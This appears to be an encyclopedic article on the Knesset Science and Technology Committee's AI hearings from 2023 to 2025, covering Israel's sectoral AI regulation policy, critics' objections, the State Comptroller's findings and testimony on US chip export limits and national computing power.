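# Hearings on Artificial Intelligence in the Science and Technology Committee of Israel's Knesset

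## The committee, its AI subcommittee and how a hearing works

The Science and Technology Committee is a standing committee of the Knesset, Israel's 120-member parliament, and oversees government policy on science and technology. Since 2023, the committee and its Subcommittee on Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies have held hearings on AI, where members question ministries, companies and researchers. The hearings have covered subjects such as regulation, computing power, jobs, schools and deepfakes (synthetic or altered images, sound or video that make a real person appear to say or do something they did not).

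The documented hearings all took place during the term of the 25th Knesset, which voters elected in November 2022 and replaced in October 2026. During that term, the government decided to leave AI rules to the existing regulator of each field, such as health or banking, rather than promote one general AI law. The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, which leads civilian AI policy, set out that position in a policy paper. The committee therefore mainly questioned the government about its AI policy and did much less work on legislation.

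### What the committee may do

The Knesset forms its committees in proportion to party strength. The encyclopedia article *Committees of the Knesset* says they exist to relieve the plenary, the full chamber, of some of its debates and to allow closer supervision of particular fields. Ayman Odeh, the committee's chair in 2023, called oversight of the ministry a main part of a committee's job when he opened the session recorded in the Knesset's *Protocol No. 6 of the Science and Technology Committee* (2023).

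The committee's formal powers come from Section 42 of Basic Law: The Government, one of the statutes that serve in place of a written constitution in Israel. The section obliges the government to give the Knesset and its committees information on request. A committee can also require a minister to appear, or a civil servant if it goes through the responsible minister or informs them. The section gives no general power over private citizens, so technology companies and university researchers attend voluntarily, at the committee's invitation.

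Even with officials, the committee relies largely on goodwill. At the February 2023 session Ofir Akunis, then the innovation minister, was presenting a work plan that put AI first among the fields where he wanted Israel to go deeper. He stopped to ask who was there from the Finance Ministry, and nobody answered. Akunis called this a serious matter and asked Odeh, the chair, to tell the finance minister that his official had failed to come before the legislature. He sought only this complaint, not a penalty. Some minutes later it turned out that the official was following on Zoom.

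A committee also prepares bills that the plenary refers to it. It reviews and amends the text, then sends it back for further votes, since only the plenary can pass a law. The agendas of the AI sessions with published protocols list discussion topics and one motion, but no bills.

An oversight session usually produces a set of conclusions, which do not bind the government. In some procedures the ministries must reply to the Knesset, but they can still reject the committee's recommendations.

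### The chairs

Odeh, of the mainly Arab opposition list Hadash-Ta'al, led the committee for two years. The Knesset's *Protocol No. 55 of the Science and Technology Committee* (2025) records his replacement on 21 January 2025 by Yasser Hujeirat of the United Arab List (Ra'am), another opposition party. Under rule 106(a)(1) of the Knesset's rules of procedure, a committee elects its chair from among its members on the recommendation of the House Committee, which handles the parliament's internal arrangements. Ofir Katz, the House Committee's chair and a member of the governing Likud party, put Hujeirat's name to the vote and declared the result unanimous. The sitting lasted fifteen minutes, including speeches. Odeh said that science was Hujeirat's profession, and Ahmad Tibi, an ally of Odeh's, said that the coalition had no science expert.

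The Knesset customarily leaves some committees to the opposition, which helps explain why a coalition politician would propose an opposition chair. An opposition chair has a political interest in finding fault with ministries, while the governing parties keep their majority in the plenary.

Orit Farkash-Hacohen, who chaired the AI subcommittee, had a more personal stake. As innovation minister in the previous government, she had published the draft of the policy paper in October 2022, so she later questioned officials about a policy she had helped write. Her party, National Unity, was in opposition for most of this period but sat in an emergency government from October 2023 to June 2024. "Opposition chair" therefore describes her more accurately at the subcommittee's January 2025 session than at its spring 2024 sessions.

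### From the agenda to the protocol

A subject can reach the agenda in several ways. The chair can convene a session, as Farkash-Hacohen did on AI and employment in May 2024. A member can also press for one. Ynetnews' *Knesset discussing dangers of artificial intelligence* reports that Farkash-Hacohen initiated the full committee's AI hearing of June 2023, and describes it as the Knesset's first debate on the issue in years.

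The plenary can also refer a subject to the subcommittee. The subcommittee's session of 15 January 2025 came from an urgent motion for the agenda, which is a member's request for a prompt plenary debate. Farkash-Hacohen proposed the motion with Vladimir Beliak, from the opposition, and Yitzhak Kroizer, from a party then in the coalition. According to her opening remarks in the Knesset's *Protocol No. 9 of the Subcommittee on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the plenary accepted the motion and passed it to the subcommittee, which was to discuss it and obtain the ministries' response, as the law requires.

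Before some sessions, the Knesset's Research and Information Center, the parliament's own research service, writes a background paper. For the June 2023 hearing, its researcher Roy Goldschmidt wrote an overview, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated five days before the session. It explained how generative AI makes new text, images, sound or code from a short request, and discussed the likely effects on jobs, disinformation, discrimination by algorithms and copyright. It also described the Israeli government's decisions so far and compared them with draft European rules and American policy. A member who read it would have known the main terms and open questions before the hearing.

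The overview also exposes a weakness in the committee's position, since members relied on the National AI Program's own director for its total budget. Several government bodies run the programme jointly, and it funds research, computing and skills. Goldschmidt could not find a full published outline of it or work out its total budget, so he wrote to the director, Ziv Katzir, who answered on 1 June 2023 that the investment was one billion shekels in two instalments.

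The centre can assess Israel's AI policy more independently by comparing it with other countries' policies. *National strategies and programs for artificial intelligence* (Goldschmidt, 2024), written at Farkash-Hacohen's request, compared Israel with the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Singapore. South Korea's strategy had an appendix listing 100 concrete tasks and the ministries responsible for them. The paper found that Israel had defined relatively few tasks and left much of its strategy as a statement of general direction. This finding did not depend on an official's answer to an email, although parts of the paper did.

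Invitations then go out to a wide range of people. For the employment session, the Knesset's *Protocol No. 3 of the Subcommittee on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists 27 invitees, including officials from the Labour Ministry, the army and the Bank of Israel, economists, a trade union chair and a Goldman Sachs partner who had come from London. Farkash-Hacohen is the only Knesset member on the attendance list. In January 2025, there were 43 invitees, and six other subcommittee members were on the attendance list with her.

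The Knesset's staff print a caution under each list that the names and titles come from a computerised invitation system and that there may be inaccuracies and omissions. Protocol 9 lists the venture capitalist Michael Eisenberg among those taking part online, but Farkash-Hacohen announced that he would appear in a recorded video, and another witness said that he was abroad and had sent one. In May 2024 the chair asked whether Yifat, evidently the Labour Ministry official Yifat Sitruan, was in the room, and was told not yet. A name on the list is therefore weak evidence that someone attended and no evidence that they spoke. Newspaper previews are even weaker evidence. Ynetnews reported that Google, the Defense Ministry and experts from Harvard were expected at the June 2023 hearing, which shows only whom the organisers hoped to see.

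The chair opens the session and decides who speaks when. In January 2025 Farkash-Hacohen asked Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, to begin with a factual briefing on the chip export limits the United States had announced two days before. Ariel Sobelman of the Institute for National Security Studies, a research institute in Tel Aviv, was to speak next, followed by Eisenberg's video and Daniel Schreiber, a founder of the insurance company Lemonade. The government's representatives came last. She used a similar order for the employment session, with industry speaking first.

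In this sequence, officials have to answer a case that others have already made. In January 2025, before any of them had spoken, Farkash-Hacohen said that the government did not grasp what was happening and was not reacting at the right pace or with the right resources. Her remarks are good evidence of the subcommittee's criticism, but assessing the government's actual performance requires the replies and outside data. By contrast, when Akunis appeared in 2023, Odeh had the minister speak first, with questions to follow.

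Participants can ask questions during a presentation. Farkash-Hacohen interrupted Eliabayev to ask how many countries shared Israel's category under the American rules. He said about 150. "Yemen," she added, and she repeated the comparison a little later to stress that the matter was not purely technical. Sobelman, himself a witness, also asked Eliabayev a question. A hearing is closer to a chaired discussion than to a cross-examination, and witnesses speak at length and use slides.

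At the end of a hearing the chair sums up, and the committee may then send its conclusions by letter. The Knesset's *Summary and decisions of a joint session on human capital from Arab society* (2023) is an example from outside AI. The Science and Technology Committee and the Special Committee for Young People met on 13 June 2023 to discuss bringing more Arab citizens into the technology industry. On 12 July they sent their summary and decisions to the ministers of innovation, the interior, labour and education. Although the committees called them decisions, the ministers did not have to carry them out.

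Finally, the Knesset publishes the protocol, a nearly verbatim transcript that opens with a number, an agenda and the attendance list. When Sobelman said that the American limits would bring "humiliation" when he meant "influence" (the Hebrew words differ by one letter), the stenographer kept the slip, an anonymous heckler's joke about it and Sobelman's reply. The protocol leaves out the slides and only notes that a speaker was showing a presentation, so readers sometimes have a speaker's comments on a chart but not the chart itself.

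### The AI subcommittee and the record of sessions

The subcommittee probably started in late 2023 or early 2024, but the decision that created it has not been found. The earliest dated evidence of it is Goldschmidt's paper of 11 April 2024, which names Farkash-Hacohen as its chair. On 15 May 2024 she listed earlier discussions on ethics and regulation, deepfakes, and technological independence. The discussion on deepfakes dealt with material from the war that began in October 2023. In January 2025, Sobelman said that the subcommittee had identified a developing crisis in Israeli AI a year earlier.

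The employment session is number 3, which implies two earlier protocols, but Farkash-Hacohen named three earlier subjects. One sitting may have covered two of those subjects, or she may have counted the full committee's hearing of June 2023.

In January 2025 she said that the subcommittee gave a platform to technology industry leaders who saw AI as a geopolitical race, and that it aimed to challenge the government's "conception". In Israel that word recalls the mistaken assumptions that preceded the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, so the charge was serious, even though she added that she was not drawing a comparison.

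The table lists the AI sessions that can be documented for the committee and its AI subcommittee. The date of the June 2023 session is inferred from events mentioned in the press preview, and the chair listed for it is the person who held the post at the time.

| Date | Body | Chair | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2023 | Committee | Ayman Odeh | Opportunities, risks and the question of regulation |
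| Before 15 May 2024 | AI subcommittee | Orit Farkash-Hacohen | Ethics and regulation |
| Before 15 May 2024 | AI subcommittee | Orit Farkash-Hacohen | Deepfakes and manipulation in wartime |
| Before 15 May 2024 | AI subcommittee | Orit Farkash-Hacohen | Technological independence and infrastructure |
| 15 May 2024 | AI subcommittee | Orit Farkash-Hacohen | Employment |
| Before 15 January 2025 | AI subcommittee | Orit Farkash-Hacohen | Energy |
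| 15 January 2025 | AI subcommittee | Orit Farkash-Hacohen | Israel's decline in AI compared with other countries |
| 11 February 2025 | Committee | Yasser Hujeirat | AI in schools |
| February 2025 | Committee | Yasser Hujeirat | Online harm |

The list is incomplete. Protocols 4 to 8 of the subcommittee fall between May 2024 and January 2025, and of those sessions only the one on energy is known, from a passing remark by Eliabayev. No record of the subcommittee has been found after protocol 9. Under its new chair, the full committee went on to hold the schools session, recorded in the Knesset's *Protocol No. 58 of the Science and Technology Committee* (2025), and to discuss online harm. No protocol of an AI session by either body has been found for March 2025 to December 2026, but the hearings may have continued.

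Other parts of the Knesset also took up AI. The Health Committee discussed AI in the health system two days before the subcommittee's session of January 2025 (Knesset, *Protocol No. 288 of the Health Committee*, 2025). In June 2026 the Constitution Committee began to consider compulsory labels for deepfakes in election propaganda, according to *The Revolution That Will Change the Elections* (Gabbay, 2026). The Research and Information Center also continued to study AI. *The Knesset Warns* (Kahan, 2026) describes its study of how AI makes it easier to mass-produce fake accounts and personalised false news before a vote.

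That vote, on 27 October 2026, ended the Knesset that the subcommittee belonged to. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc won 53 seats and the parties opposed to him won 67, and the new members took their oath on 10 November, according to Xinhua's *Israel's new parliament sworn in as opposition moves to take control* (2026). Each new Knesset elects its own standing committees. The first step was to set up a 22-member panel under Roy Folkman, which is to form temporary committees and prepare the make-up of the standing ones, according to i24NEWS's *Knesset approves committee to organize parliamentary work after election* (2026).

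The anti-Netanyahu majority quickly filled the most powerful posts, appointing chairs for the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee and the Finance Committee (Fried and Ettinger, 2026, *He Was Short of Coffee*). Later in November, the Knesset set up four more committees that do oversight but not legislative work, including one on crime in Arab society (Azoulay and Ettinger, 2026, *The New Committees in Eisenkot's Bloc*). Some of the month's appointments are only temporary, and *How Easy Will It Be to Cancel the Knesset's Appointments Blitz?* (Einhorn, 2026) explains the distinction. It is still uncertain who will lead the Science and Technology Committee in the new Knesset and whether it will have an AI subcommittee again.

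## The Innovation Ministry's policy paper and the committee's questions about it

The policy paper grew out of government decision 212 of 1 August 2021, a broad decision on innovation and the technology industry. The decision made the innovation minister responsible for the government's AI policy, including regulation, data, ethics, civilian cooperation with other countries and the use of AI in public services. The minister was to take account of internationally accepted principles, such as those that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019. National planning on AI had been under way since May 2018, according to the State Comptroller of Israel (2024), but the government still had no settled policy on regulating AI.

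### The draft of October 2022

The ministry's *Regulation and Ethics Policy in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Israel* (2022) opens with nine pages by Farkash-Hacohen: a letter, a statement of principles and explanatory notes. Her ministry and the Justice Ministry's department for economic legislation wrote the much longer professional annex that follows. Farkash-Hacohen signed the draft on 30 October 2022, two days before the general election. She wrote that this was the first time Israel had put government principles on the use of AI out for public comment, and that she intended to adopt them as policy.

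Her main decision was against a general AI law "at this stage". She explained that many other countries were taking the same approach and that the technology was still early in its development. She added that the policy might change once the field had matured and its implications were clearer.

Under the draft, each existing regulator would first examine whether its own field needs specific rules, while keeping to a uniform government policy. A health regulator, for instance, would check whether its present rules already cover diagnostic software. Any new rules should depend on the level of risk and match, as far as possible, those of developed countries and international organisations.

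The draft also recommends that regulators prefer "soft" tools, which guide companies without binding them by law. These include ethical principles, regulators' recommendations, voluntary standards and self-regulation, with or without supervision. It calls for rules to develop in stages, with pilots and regulatory "sandboxes", in which a company can test a system under controlled conditions. The public, industry and universities would have a say in whether further rules were needed.

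The draft also proposes six ethical principles, adapted from the OECD's. Some are much more demanding for companies than others.

| Principle | What the draft asks |
|---|---|
| Growth and Israeli leadership in innovation | Use trustworthy AI responsibly as a means to growth, welfare and national leadership |
| People at the centre | Respect the rule of law, basic rights and public interests, especially dignity and privacy |
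| Equality | Take into account the need for equality and the risk of bias and wrongful discrimination |
| Transparency and explainability | Take into account the need to tell people about AI that affects them and to explain its decisions |
| Reliability, security and safety | Take reasonable measures to reduce risks throughout a system's life |
| Accountability | Take responsibility for a system's proper functioning and for the other principles |

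Under the draft's principle on explaining decisions, a company can "take into account" the need to explain a decision and still not explain it. The principle is also qualified by how much the decision affects the person and by what the technology allows. The wording on safety is firmer because it calls for measures. However, according to the explanatory notes, the principles do not replace existing law and are meant as a basis for discussion between regulators.

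Farkash-Hacohen also instructed her ministry's director general to set up a team from several ministries, with regulators and industry, to recommend a common tool for managing AI risk. Under her plan, a government knowledge and coordination centre in the Innovation Ministry would keep the policy up to date, advise regulators and help them map how companies in their fields used AI. It would also run two forums, one for regulators and experts in technology, policy and law, and one open to industry, academics, civil society and the public. Israel would also take an active part in writing international rules and standards, because they affect Israeli companies.

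The nine pages contain no budget or deadline for any of these steps.

### The case for a light approach, and the first critics

The better argument for the draft is that Israel already had laws that applied to AI. The annex reviews them, covering privacy, discrimination, contracts, consumer protection, negligence and other civil wrongs, sector-specific rules and administrative law. For example, if a lender's software wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group, a court or regulator may already have grounds to act. On this view, a general AI law would partly duplicate existing duties, and lawmakers would have to define a technology that was still changing quickly.

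Farkash-Hacohen called her approach "responsible innovation", a balance between protecting individuals and supporting an industry on which Israel's growth and security depend. Israeli companies sell largely abroad, so rules that differed from those of their main markets would add costs without necessarily protecting more people. The draft therefore favors matching foreign rules, although it leaves open which ones.

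She wrote in her notes that Israel had a leading industry but a significant gap in government infrastructure and regulation for AI, partly because it had never had an orderly policy.

The Israel Democracy Institute, a research institute in Jerusalem, replied to the call for comments. In the *Opinion for the Science Ministry on Artificial Intelligence*, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler and three co-authors mostly left the ethical principles aside and concentrated on the plan for regulation. Goldschmidt summarised their objections for the committee in his overview of June 2023:

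- Soft, ethical regulation alone was out of step with developments elsewhere and would open a needless gap between Israel and other developed countries.
- The draft concentrated on the private market and ignored the use of AI by public bodies.
- It treated AI in isolation from neighbouring fields such as privacy and cyber security, where Israeli regulation had already failed.

The first objection is a reasonable challenge to Farkash-Hacohen's claim that many countries took the same view, since the European Union was then preparing a comprehensive law. It describes the draft less accurately, because the draft gives priority to soft tools but allows binding rules in a particular field.

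The second is harder to answer. Decision 212 had expressly made the minister responsible for the public sector's use of AI, and a citizen who is refused a benefit cannot turn to another state for it. The annex does discuss administrative law, which governs public bodies, but only on a single page, according to its table of contents.

The third objection challenged the basis of the light approach. The institute argued that a policy on AI could not make up for failures in the laws it relied on. If AI is regulated mainly through existing law, weak privacy law means weak AI regulation. The annex has separate sections on privacy, so the connection had been noticed.

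### Akunis reports to the committee

When Akunis presented the ministry's work plan on 27 February 2023, the draft policy paper was four months old and the new government had not yet adopted a final version. The government had, however, approved the National AI Program three days earlier in decision 173, so members had a good opportunity to hear what the minister intended to do about regulation.

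According to Protocol No. 6, he called AI "a very professional subject, very heavy" and declined to expand. He observed that Microsoft, not any government, had seen the need for some limits on AI software. He said the subject would come up in the ministerial committee on science and technology and in the national council for civilian research and development.

In his remarks on AI, Akunis did not mention the draft of his predecessor, Farkash-Hacohen, though in the same presentation he praised a school technology programme that had begun under her and promised to expand it. His research priorities also continued hers. In September 2022 she had taken to ministers a list of national priorities that included AI, quantum technology, food technology and space, and all four appeared in his plan. The research agenda therefore changed little with the change of government. Akunis gave AI rules a few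 sentences and promised discussion elsewhere.

### The hearing of June 2023

The committee held another session on the subject in June, titled "Artificial intelligence: opportunities, risks and the question of regulation". By then ChatGPT had made AI a widespread public concern. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just visited Israel, and on 5 June Netanyahu announced that he would convene teams to consider a national policy.

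The session almost certainly took place on Monday 12 June. Ynetnews's preview said it would be on a Monday and placed Netanyahu's statement in the previous week. Goldschmidt's overview for the session is dated Wednesday 7 June. The preview appeared no later than 13 June, according to a list of the reporter's articles, so 12 June is the only Monday that fits.

It is less clear who presided. Odeh was still the committee's chair, and Maki's *Knesset Meeting on Arab Employment in High-Tech* (2023), on the website of the Israeli Communist Party, reports that he chaired the joint session on Arab employment on 13 June. But Ynetnews described Farkash-Hacohen as "holding" the AI debate, so she may have chaired it. No protocol or later report of the hearing has been found, so it is not known who spoke or what they asked the ministry.

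According to the preview, the organisers planned to ask how the Knesset could help Israeli technology companies lead in AI, and how it could protect the public from dangers that required the government to take responsibility. They expected the Israel Democracy Institute, among others, to attend, so the draft's critics may have been able to make their case in person.

Farkash-Hacohen's text, which Ynetnews inaccurately called "regulation rules" for AI, was a draft for comment that argued against a general law. The government was also doing more than Ynetnews's statement that its activity "hardly deals with the issue" suggested. Goldschmidt listed a team from several ministries examining AI in finance, about 5.5 million shekels for Hebrew and Arabic language data, and a call for proposals for software that would help explain AI decisions. These were modest steps, but the finance team was an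 early example of the field-by-field work that the draft recommended.

### What the research paper told members

Goldschmidt's overview gave members much to ask about beyond the draft. On jobs, he cited an American study from March 2023 which estimated that language models could affect about 10% of the tasks in 80% of American jobs, and about half of the tasks in 19%. Well-paid occupations were more exposed than badly paid ones, contrary to the usual assumption that automation mainly threatens manual work. He contrasted this with a World Economic Forum survey, which he read as predicting more new jobs than lost ones by 2027.

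He wrote that the usual remedies for disinformation, fact-checking and teaching people to judge what they read, would not necessarily work against false material made with AI, though companies were developing AI tools to detect and label it. He mostly listed open questions about copyright, including who owns a work made with AI and whether training a model on protected works is infringement or fair use.

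He also introduced the "alignment problem", the difficulty of making an AI system's behaviour match human norms and values. He divided it into a technical question of how to build values into a system and a normative question of which values to choose. Soft ethical principles help somewhat with choosing values but very little with building them into a system.

His comparison with Europe and the United States mattered most for the policy paper. He contrasted Israel's official support for soft regulation with the European draft law, which sorted AI systems by risk. The draft law would ban some uses, such as social scoring, predictive policing and software that claims to read emotions at work or in schools. It classed systems that could harm health, safety or basic rights as high-risk. Companies supplying the large general models behind chatbots would have to assess and reduce risks, register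 their models in a European database, disclose that content came from AI and publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training.

The European draft, like the Israeli one, matched rules to risk and encouraged regulatory sandboxes. The main difference was that the European duties would be legally binding and apply to every field at once.

American policy was closer to Israel's. A White House memorandum of November 2020 told federal agencies to avoid rules that would hold back innovation, and left each to act within its own area. The agencies also had to draw up plans for regulating AI, but Goldschmidt reported that only a few of the 41 had done so by June 2023. An October 2022 plan for an AI "bill of rights" put more weight on the risks but remained a recommendation.

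The American experience is a warning for Israel's approach, although Goldschmidt did not draw that conclusion. A policy that relies on sectoral regulators needs a way to make them act. The White House had at least required its agencies to produce plans, and most had not done so. In her draft, Farkash-Hacohen asked Israeli regulators to examine whether rules were needed but set no deadline for them to report.

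### The final text and the regulation centre

The Innovation Ministry and the same Justice Ministry department published the final policy paper in December 2023, fourteen months after the draft. It kept the draft's main recommendations, including the coordination centre and the expert forum.

The clearest change was in the document's standing. The draft was a minister's proposal, open to comment and at risk from the coming election. The final version was a joint publication of two ministries meant to guide the rest of government, according to Hayadan's *Israel adopts the principles of BIN for innovation and shim*, a machine-translated announcement on an Israeli science news site. It rested on government decision 173 as well as the original decision 212. The policy had survived the change to a government led by the previous one's political rivals. It is still unclear how far officials reworded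 passages in response to the public's comments.

One official, Yosef Gedalyahu, links the two versions of the paper to the later hearings. In her letter of October 2022, Farkash-Hacohen thanked Gedalyahu, then a Justice Ministry lawyer, for coordinating work on the draft with Tom Dan of her ministry. Protocol No. 3, from the AI subcommittee's session on employment in May 2024, lists Gedalyahu as the Innovation Ministry's manager for AI regulation. Farkash-Hacohen, who had issued the draft as minister, chaired the session.

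The attendance lists also indicate roughly when the coordination centre was set up. The announcement of the final paper said the government would set it up. On 11 February 2025, Protocol No. 58 lists Gedalyahu as director of the ministry's centre for AI regulation and policy, though a list from six days later calls him head of the AI field. The first title suggests that a centre existed by early 2025, more than two years after Farkash-Hacohen proposed one. The titles don't show how many people worked there or whether regulators took its advice.

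That second list comes from the report of Gila Gamliel, who was by then the innovation minister. The Knesset's *Protocol No. 59 of the Science and Technology Committee* (2025) records the session of 17 February 2025, the 500th day since the Hamas attack. Hujeirat presided, and the agenda was the ministry's general activity. Before the professional discussion, he showed a video about the hostages in Gaza and invited their relatives and the families of soldiers killed in the war to speak. Einav Zangauker, whose son was a hostage, told Gamliel to look her in the eye and demanded that the government complete the deal for the hostages' release.

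Such a session is poorly suited to detailed questions about AI rules. The agenda covered the whole ministry, and the invitees included the heads of the space agency, the Innovation Authority's deputy director and the directors of regional research centres. Even without the war, members would have had to divide their time between AI regulation and the ministry's other work.

In April 2025 the Privacy Protection Authority, which enforces Israel's privacy law, issued a draft guideline on how that law applies to AI systems. The guideline builds on the policy paper and follows its central idea, because the authority interpreted a law it already enforced instead of waiting for a new one. It also partly meets the Israel Democracy Institute's third objection, because it deals with AI and privacy together. But the authority issued it sixteen months after the final policy paper, and only as a draft.

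### Did the committee change the policy?

The evidence for the critics' three arguments is uneven. They are largely right that the policy paper itself lacks legal force, because its principles do not change existing law and a regulator can consider new rules and decide against them. Supporters would answer that the force comes from regulators' existing powers. That depends on how often regulators use those powers, and the finance team and the privacy guideline are only two examples.

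The draft clearly supports the critics on deadlines. Goldschmidt's comparison of national strategies in April 2024 also supported them, finding that Israel had defined few concrete tasks.

The regulation centre's funding is harder to judge, because the best-known figures are for the National AI Program. Goldschmidt reported that, under decision 173, the Finance Ministry was to provide up to 500 million shekels for the programme, with partner bodies adding their own funds, for use between 2023 and 2026. More money for the programme would not by itself strengthen the centre, which could remain very small.

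There is no good evidence that the committee changed the paper. The refusal to promote a general law, the reliance on sectoral regulators and the coordination centre were already in the draft before the 25th Knesset was elected. Decision 173 came nearly four months before the June 2023 hearing. The employment session, the Gamliel report and the other dated sessions of 2024 and 2025 came after the final text.

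The committee's best chance to influence the paper was therefore the June hearing, six months before publication. Even if a passage in the final paper answered one of the critics, the hearing would not clearly be the cause, because the Israel Democracy Institute had sent its opinion directly to the ministry and officials were reviewing the public's comments anyway. Crediting the committee would require a letter from it requesting a particular change, or an official's statement that the hearing had prompted one.

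## Testimony on national strategy, computing power and lighter regulation

The AI subcommittee's first sessions dealt mainly with the dangers of AI, such as deepfakes in wartime. By the spring of 2024 Farkash-Hacohen was at least as worried that Israel was losing a geopolitical race, and most of the industry witnesses she invited agreed with her.

Goldschmidt's April 2024 comparison of national strategies gave Israel's rankings in two indexes. In the June 2023 index by Tortoise, a British media company, Israel came seventh overall, down from fifth in 2021. It ranked third in commercial activity, but 28th in infrastructure and 47th in government strategy. In an index of governments' readiness for AI by the consulting firm Oxford Insights, Israel fell from 20th to 30th in a single year, just below Saudi Arabia. Goldschmidt cautioned that Tortoise may have ranked Israel so low in government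 strategy only because the country had not yet published one.

The session on employment on 15 May 2024 also dealt partly with the AI race. According to Protocol No. 3, Farkash-Hacohen opened with research estimating that 47% of American employees were at high risk of being replaced by automation in the coming decades. She gave a preliminary figure of 33% of jobs for Israel. Tomer Simon, Microsoft Israel's chief scientist, answered that AI mostly assists workers and seldom replaces them. He said that in 1589 the English queen told the inventor of a knitting machine that it would make beggars of her subjects, although the textile industry later made England rich. Citing the economic historian Karl Polanyi, Simon argued that states create free markets, and that Israel's government therefore had to take an active part if the country was to become an AI power.

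Ynetnews' *Top Israeli tech investor blasts government for 'amateurish' AI strategy* reports that the venture capitalist Michael Eisenberg told the subcommittee the Knesset was "full of amateurs" who had no operational plan. He asked who was in charge of bringing home Israeli experts such as Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI. He also wanted the state to spend $7 billion on AI instead of about $700 million. The $700 million figure is puzzling, because the one billion shekels approved for the National AI Program came to less than $300 million.

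This appearance probably took place in the summer of 2024. Ynetnews gives the date only as a Tuesday, but it describes Sutskever as setting up a new company, which he announced on 19 June 2024, and it quotes the rankings from Goldschmidt's paper, which Tortoise replaced that September. Eisenberg's remark in January 2025 that he had spoken there "a few months ago" also fits this date.

### The State Comptroller's report

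In November 2024 the State Comptroller, Israel's state auditor, supported the critics in *National preparedness in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024). He found that the government had not approved a comprehensive national plan six years after the prime minister's decision on the subject, and that no single body had overall responsibility for writing one. The government had also been slow to spend the money that ministers had approved. It had used about 30 million of the 270 million shekels meant for a national supercomputer, and 34 million of the 62 million meant for training experts, mostly for universities and not for industry.

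The report partly vindicated Farkash-Hacohen. She had launched a national programme as minister in July 2022, and the Comptroller found that it was not carried out after the change of government, according to Globes' *State Comptroller slams gov't for Israel's AI lag*.

The report also listed Israel's falls in the rankings. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that Israel had dropped in the Tortoise index from fifth of 62 countries in 2019 to ninth of 83 in 2024. The Comptroller acknowledged that Israel remained in the top third of the various indices.

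On 9 December 2024 the State Control Committee discussed the Comptroller's findings. The Knesset's *Protocol No. 164 of the State Control Committee* (2024) records the chair, Mickey Levy, saying that Israel was floundering in mud. He complained that nobody coordinated the work, but said he was not hinting at a new ministry, since Israel had enough of them. Many of the officials invited, including Ziv Katzir, director of the National AI Program, appeared before Farkash-Hacohen on the same subject five weeks later.

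### The American chip rule

The subcommittee met on the morning of 15 January 2025, following an urgent motion to discuss the Comptroller's findings. But much of the session dealt with a rule that President Joe Biden's administration had published two days earlier, limiting exports of the advanced chips that train and run AI models. According to Protocol No. 9, the session lasted less than two hours, and Farkash-Hacohen asked the officials to keep to five or six minutes each.

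In the opening briefing, Uri Eliabayev said the rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and its closest allies, 18 countries by his count, could buy advanced chips without limit. About 25 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, could buy none. Israel was among the roughly 150 countries in between, and its quota was 50,000 chips. A country in this middle tier could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Orders of up to 1,700 chips, mainly for universities, hospitals and research bodies, needed no licence. He said that Meta alone, by comparison, had 350,000 chips.

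Witnesses disagreed about what Israel's place in the middle tier meant. Ariel Sobelman of the Institute for National Security Studies thought there was a fair chance that the Americans had put Israel there because of its decline in AI. He argued that economic size could not explain the decision, because New Zealand, with an economy half the size of Israel's, was in the top tier, while Switzerland and India were in the middle one. He also pointed to American fears that technology would leak out of Israel. His examples show that something other than wealth mattered, but they fit the fear of leaks at least as well as they fit a decline in AI.

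After Biden's visit in July 2022, Farkash-Hacohen helped to set up a working group with the Americans, called Trusted Technologies, to settle their concerns about information security. She said that the current government had let it fade away, and that Israel might otherwise have been in a different tier.

### How much computing power Israel needs

Sobelman mainly asked for a much larger national computer. He compared dependence on foreign computing to dependence on foreign water, wheat or energy, which Israel has spent heavily to avoid. Without its own computers, he argued, Israeli industry could build applications but not the underlying models, and even those applications would mostly run on servers abroad.

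He measured computing power in petaflops. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

| Computer | Petaflops | Sobelman's estimate of its world rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's private supercomputer in Israel | 41.5 | About 35th |
| Planned state supercomputer, with the best chips | 99 | 13th |
| The same, with chips Israel could actually get | 40.3 | 35th |
| Sobelman's proposed national target | 1,289 | A leading place until 2027 |
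| World's most powerful computer at the time | 1,742 | First |

In the transcript, Sobelman gives the target first as 1,289 petaflops and later as 2,289. The lower number is almost certainly right. He said his target would use a little less than half of the American quota. In a policy paper dated the same day, he and Michael Genkin calculated that 1,289 petaflops would take 304.5 million of the 790 million processing units allowed. That is 39% of the quota, or the equivalent of about 19,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The higher number would take more than two thirds. Farkash-Hacohen also used 1,290 in her closing remarks.

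Sobelman put the cost at about 4 billion shekels, compared with 290 million for the state computer then out to tender. He called the 4 billion half a percent of GDP, but Israel's GDP was about 2 trillion shekels, so it was closer to 0.2%. Computers age quickly, and he said that spending would later have to rise to around 1.75% of GDP, or some 35 billion shekels at the size of the economy then, for Israel to keep its position. He argued that the investment would pay for itself, as studies had found for the state's larger grants to the chipmaker Intel.

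He also wanted the Knesset to pass a national technology law modeled on the American CHIPS Act, which combines money for chip production with spending on research and education. In their paper, Sobelman and Genkin proposed that the Israeli law should be based on a national vision for AI, and that one body should have the authority to carry out the strategy. They had chosen their target for the big computer so that Israel could train a frontier model within three months. Frontier models are the most advanced of the large models on which other AI products are built. But Sobelman and Genkin conceded that training these large models might be beyond Israel's means without foreign partners, even with a huge investment, which weakens the case for the computer.

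Katzir rejected the target. He was planning a computer of about 2,000 chips and thought Israel needed machines in the world's top 50. He said that moving from the top 50 to the top ten would raise the price about tenfold and bring little benefit, because very few users need machines that large. He was thinking of the roughly 2,000 Israeli companies that apply AI in fields such as medicine, farming and finance. Sobelman replied that Israel would be in a very bad state if it ranked that low. Farkash-Hacohen suggested that 4 billion shekels might be worth spending, and Katzir answered that he was not the finance minister.

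Katzir was also calmer about the American quota. He said that 50,000 chips a year was eight to ten times what Israel used, that older chips were exempt, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 15,000. He said the rule would not threaten Israeli research in the next two or three years, but he agreed that Israel's place among the second-tier countries was troubling.

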